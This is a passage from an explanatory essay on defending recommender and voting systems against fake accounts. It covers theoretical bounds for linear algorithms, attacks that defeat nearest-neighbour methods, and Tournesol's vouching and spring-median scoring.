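Before a user, Ana, has rated any films, a linear algorithm's forecast of her ratings is a weighted average of what it would predict from the honest profiles alone and from the false ones alone. As she rates films, the profiles that predicted her ratings well gain weight, so the algorithm doesn't need to identify the false ones. Suppose half the profiles are false, and that the honest half gives each of her actual ratings a probability of 0.8 while the false half gives it 0.4. The weight of the honest half relative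 to the false half doubles with every rating, so after five ratings the false half has only about 3% of the weight.

If manipulators supply a share *r* of the profiles and Ana has rated *n* products, then

$$\text{distortion} \le \frac{1}{n}\ln\frac{1}{1-r}$$

Distortion here is the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between the system's forecasts with and without the false profiles. This divergence is a standard measure of how much two probability forecasts differ. The bound holds even if the manipulators coordinate and can see every honest rating. For a system that predicts likes and dislikes, the average loss of accuracy is at most the square root of half the distortion. If 10% of the profiles were false, a system that is normally right 80% of the time would still be right at least 75% of the time once Ana had rated 22 products. If half the profiles were false, she would have to rate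 139 products to guarantee the same minimum accuracy.

Nearest-neighbour methods don't guarantee that the error caused by an attack shrinks as a user rates more films. Van Roy and Yan describe an attacker who copies every honest profile and fills in the missing ratings with wrong ones. However many films a user rates, the copies match her ratings as well as the originals do, so they remain among her neighbours and the error doesn't shrink.

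They also tested the theory on 500 films from Netflix, using 4,000 real users as the honest data and adding false profiles that promoted half of the films. Two probabilistic methods, one exactly linear and one that becomes approximately linear with enough data, stayed within the bound even when half the profiles were false. The nearest-neighbour method exceeded it by a wide margin. The probabilistic methods showed no obvious loss of accuracy, and one of them made the smallest errors of the three when users had rated many films.

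But the bound covers the average over everything Ana rates, while a seller usually cares about one product. With 10% false profiles, all the permitted distortion could fall on a single film and shift its prediction by up to 0.23 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is nearly a full star. Van Roy and Yan acknowledge that they give no guarantee for individual products. The theory also assumes that Ana rates as the honest data would predict, which is least likely for someone with rare tastes.

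### Tournesol's public scores

The Influence Limiter, DSybil and linear algorithms all compare other people's ratings with Ana's. A system that shows everyone the same score for an item can't do that, so it has to limit influence another way.

Hoang, Faucon and colleagues (2021) describe one such system in *Tournesol*. Tournesol is an open-source platform run by a Swiss association. Volunteers use it to judge which YouTube videos deserve a wide audience. A contributor picks two videos and moves a slider towards the one that people should see more. They can also compare the videos on nine optional criteria, such as reliability and clarity. The designers chose comparisons because some people rate more generously than others.

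Tournesol tries to limit each person to one account. At its launch, it fully trusted only email addresses from organisations that seemed unlikely to produce many fake accounts, such as the World Health Organization and the Swiss university EPFL. A Gmail address doesn't qualify, because anyone can open one. The designers also planned to admit people without a trusted address through vouching, in which an existing member states that an account belongs to a real person who has no other account. Accounts with a verified email have limited vouching power, and a newcomer needs enough of it from others to be certified. In a later version, trust passes from verified members through these vouches and determines each contributor's voting rights.

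Vouching works only if fake accounts find it hard to get support from honest people. Schoenebeck, Snook and Yu point out in *Sybil Detection Using Latent Network Structure* that many defences based on social ties make this assumption and miss a simple kind of attack already found online. Yu and colleagues give an example in which each member of a network has ten links, 1% of members vote on an item, and an attacker hijacks the accounts of 0.1% of members. The attacker then has as many links to the rest of the network as there are honest voters, so even a defence that admits only one fake account per link would let in enough to match the honest vote.

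### One person, one unit of force

Tournesol therefore also needs to limit how much each admitted contributor can affect scores. Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues developed the method on which its scoring is based in *Robust Sparse Voting* (2022). They required that removing any one voter change an item's score by at most a fixed amount *L*, so *F* malicious voters can never move a score by more than *F* × *L*.

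Neither the mean nor the median meets this requirement. If a video has only one rating and it is false, both will equal the false rating. Allouah and colleagues' alternative is a median with a spring attached to zero, the neutral score. For ratings θ, the score is the value of *z* that minimises

$$\frac{z^2}{2L} + \sum_{n} |z-\theta_n|$$

Every voter pulls the score towards their own rating with the same force, however extreme that rating is. The spring pulls it back towards zero, harder the further it has moved. If *L* is 0.1, one voter can stretch the spring by 0.1 at most:

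| Ratings of one video | Median | Median with a spring |
|---|---|---|
| 1 false rating of +5 | +5 | +0.1 |
| 10 honest ratings of −1 | −1 | −1 |
| 10 honest of −1 and 8 false of +5 | −1 | −0.2 |
| 10 honest of −1 and 12 false of +5 | +5 | +0.2 |

The ordinary median fails abruptly once most ratings are false, while the version with a spring moves only a little with each false rating. The spring version protects videos that few honest people have seen, but it gives less protection than the ordinary median where honest people are a majority.

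Good new videos also start with scores near zero. In this example, a video that everyone rates +2 needs 20 voters before its score reaches 2. To reduce this effect, Allouah and colleagues designed a second measure that accepts a wider range of ratings as more people vote. If ratings are between −1 and +1 and *L* is the same, this measure equals the ordinary mean once there are 80 voters.

The full method, called Mehestan, also puts different people's scores on a common scale by comparing contributors through videos they have both scored. Stretching each person's ratings to the same range wouldn't work because people judge different videos, and someone who has watched only excellent videos would appear to dislike half of them. If everybody agrees about the videos, enough people take part, and every pair of contributors has scored some of the same videos, the method provably recovers the order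 they agree on.

Few real communities are unanimous, but Allouah and colleagues suspect that no method with a strict limit on each voter's influence can guarantee recovering the preferences of a majority. They tested Mehestan against malicious voters who gave random scores, which are much easier to withstand than scores that a group coordinates to promote one video.

Tournesol is still in use. Its browser extension adds its recommendations to YouTube's home page, even for people without an account, and lets members compare videos they have just watched. When Tournesol updated the Firefox version on 7 May 2026, the extension had 45 ratings in Mozilla's store, and Tournesol was still asking for "a very large panel of citizens". Many people use extensions without rating them, but 45 ratings is few for a project that hopes to influence what billions of people see.

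### Newcomers and people with rare tastes

Resnick and Sami answer the complaint about newcomers by saying that the loss is temporary. Their system gives useful raters more influence over time, so it wastes less information than a permanent limit would. This is a good answer for people who rate hundreds of films, but someone who rates five a year may never get past the early stage, and a service with many such members would discard much of what they know. The 2008 result means that better engineering can reduce this loss by only a constant factor.

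An operator could disadvantage newcomers less by preparing for fewer fake accounts, but only if something else makes those accounts scarce. Yu and colleagues also found that keeping members longer helps more than adding members. In their model, the number of bad recommendations falls to about a tenth if every honest person votes on ten times as many stories, but falls only slightly if there are ten times as many people with the same voting habits.

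Users with minority tastes do better under the personalised methods. The Influence Limiter and DSybil judge accounts by whether they help Ana, so people who share her unusual taste can earn her trust even if the majority disagrees with them. But she still needs enough people who share it. The average Digg story had 1,239 votes, so if 1% of users shared her taste, about 12 of those votes would be useful to her. Yu and colleagues argue that no recommender can help someone whose taste nobody shares.

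*Provably Manipulation-Resistant Reputation Systems* (2016) goes further in theory, describing a protocol for people who must repeatedly decide whether to deal with each other. The protocol guarantees a limit on each person's losses that doesn't depend on how many users there are. This guarantee holds for every group of honest users at once, even when the groups have incompatible preferences. Protecting one group therefore doesn't have to mean sacrificing another, at least when groups can make separate decisions.

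Tournesol's groups share one set of scores, and its entry rules affect whose taste those scores reflect. Hoang and colleagues acknowledge that the email rule shuts out most potential contributors. The people it admits most easily belong to universities and other established organisations. Vouching lets in others, starting with people existing members know. The designers also collect optional information about contributors' backgrounds, which could reveal an imbalance but doesn't give the people who are shut out a vote.

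### Saving up trust for one lie

The worked example shows that an account can't get around the Influence Limiter's bound by behaving well first. But the bound only limits net damage, and an attacker may not need to do any. Suppose a publisher's fake accounts give Ana accurate advice about 100 famous novels and then promote a bad novel of the publisher's own. The accounts have helped her on balance, so the system has worked as designed, even though the publisher has sold her a bad book.

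Resnick and Sami reason that attackers will have no incentive to attack if they can do only a little damage. This argument is convincing when reputation takes real effort to earn. But a program can give sound ratings to well-known books with almost no effort. The accounts that simulated disagreement on Community Notes did the same with existing notes. DSybil makes this harder because a vote earns trust only when the item still needed support. It doesn't stop an attacker who finds good obscure stories or buys an account that has already earned trust.

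Predictions that are too low are also a problem here. If false ratings lead Ana to skip a good film, she won't rate it, so the accounts responsible lose no reputation. Resnick and Sami list this selection bias as an unsolved problem. The operator could occasionally recommend films with low predictions to test them, but some of those recommendations would be bad.

Tournesol avoids most of these difficulties by never giving contributors more influence for past accuracy. This prevents attackers from gaining influence by submitting good judgements for years, but it also prevents experts from doing so.

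### Proof of one person, one account

Every method here restricts honest people less if fake accounts are scarce, so operators have more reason to check identities. Yu and colleagues review the usual options. Passports and credit cards raise privacy concerns, and text messages fail when phone numbers are cheap. Attackers can pass a CAPTCHA by getting visitors to another website to solve it. Charging a fee would undermine the reason people use such services.

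Tournesol's email check requires less personal information than a passport check would, but a contributor's work address still reveals their employer to the platform. People who judge political videos may have good reason to worry about that. Contributors can therefore keep their judgements of any video private. These judgements still count towards the public scores, but only Tournesol's server has access to them.

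Limiting each person's influence also makes it easier to protect voters' privacy when scores are published. If one voter can change a score by at most *L*, adding random noise in proportion to *L* makes it hard for an outsider to tell whether that person voted. Allouah and colleagues show how to add this protection to Mehestan. The noise doesn't hide anything from the operator, who must still know enough about contributors to check that they are different people. Hoang and colleagues wrote in 2021 that there was no reliable way to check this on a large scale. Email addresses from a trusted domain don't prove that contributors are different people, because the domain's owner, or someone who hacks it, can create as many addresses as they want.
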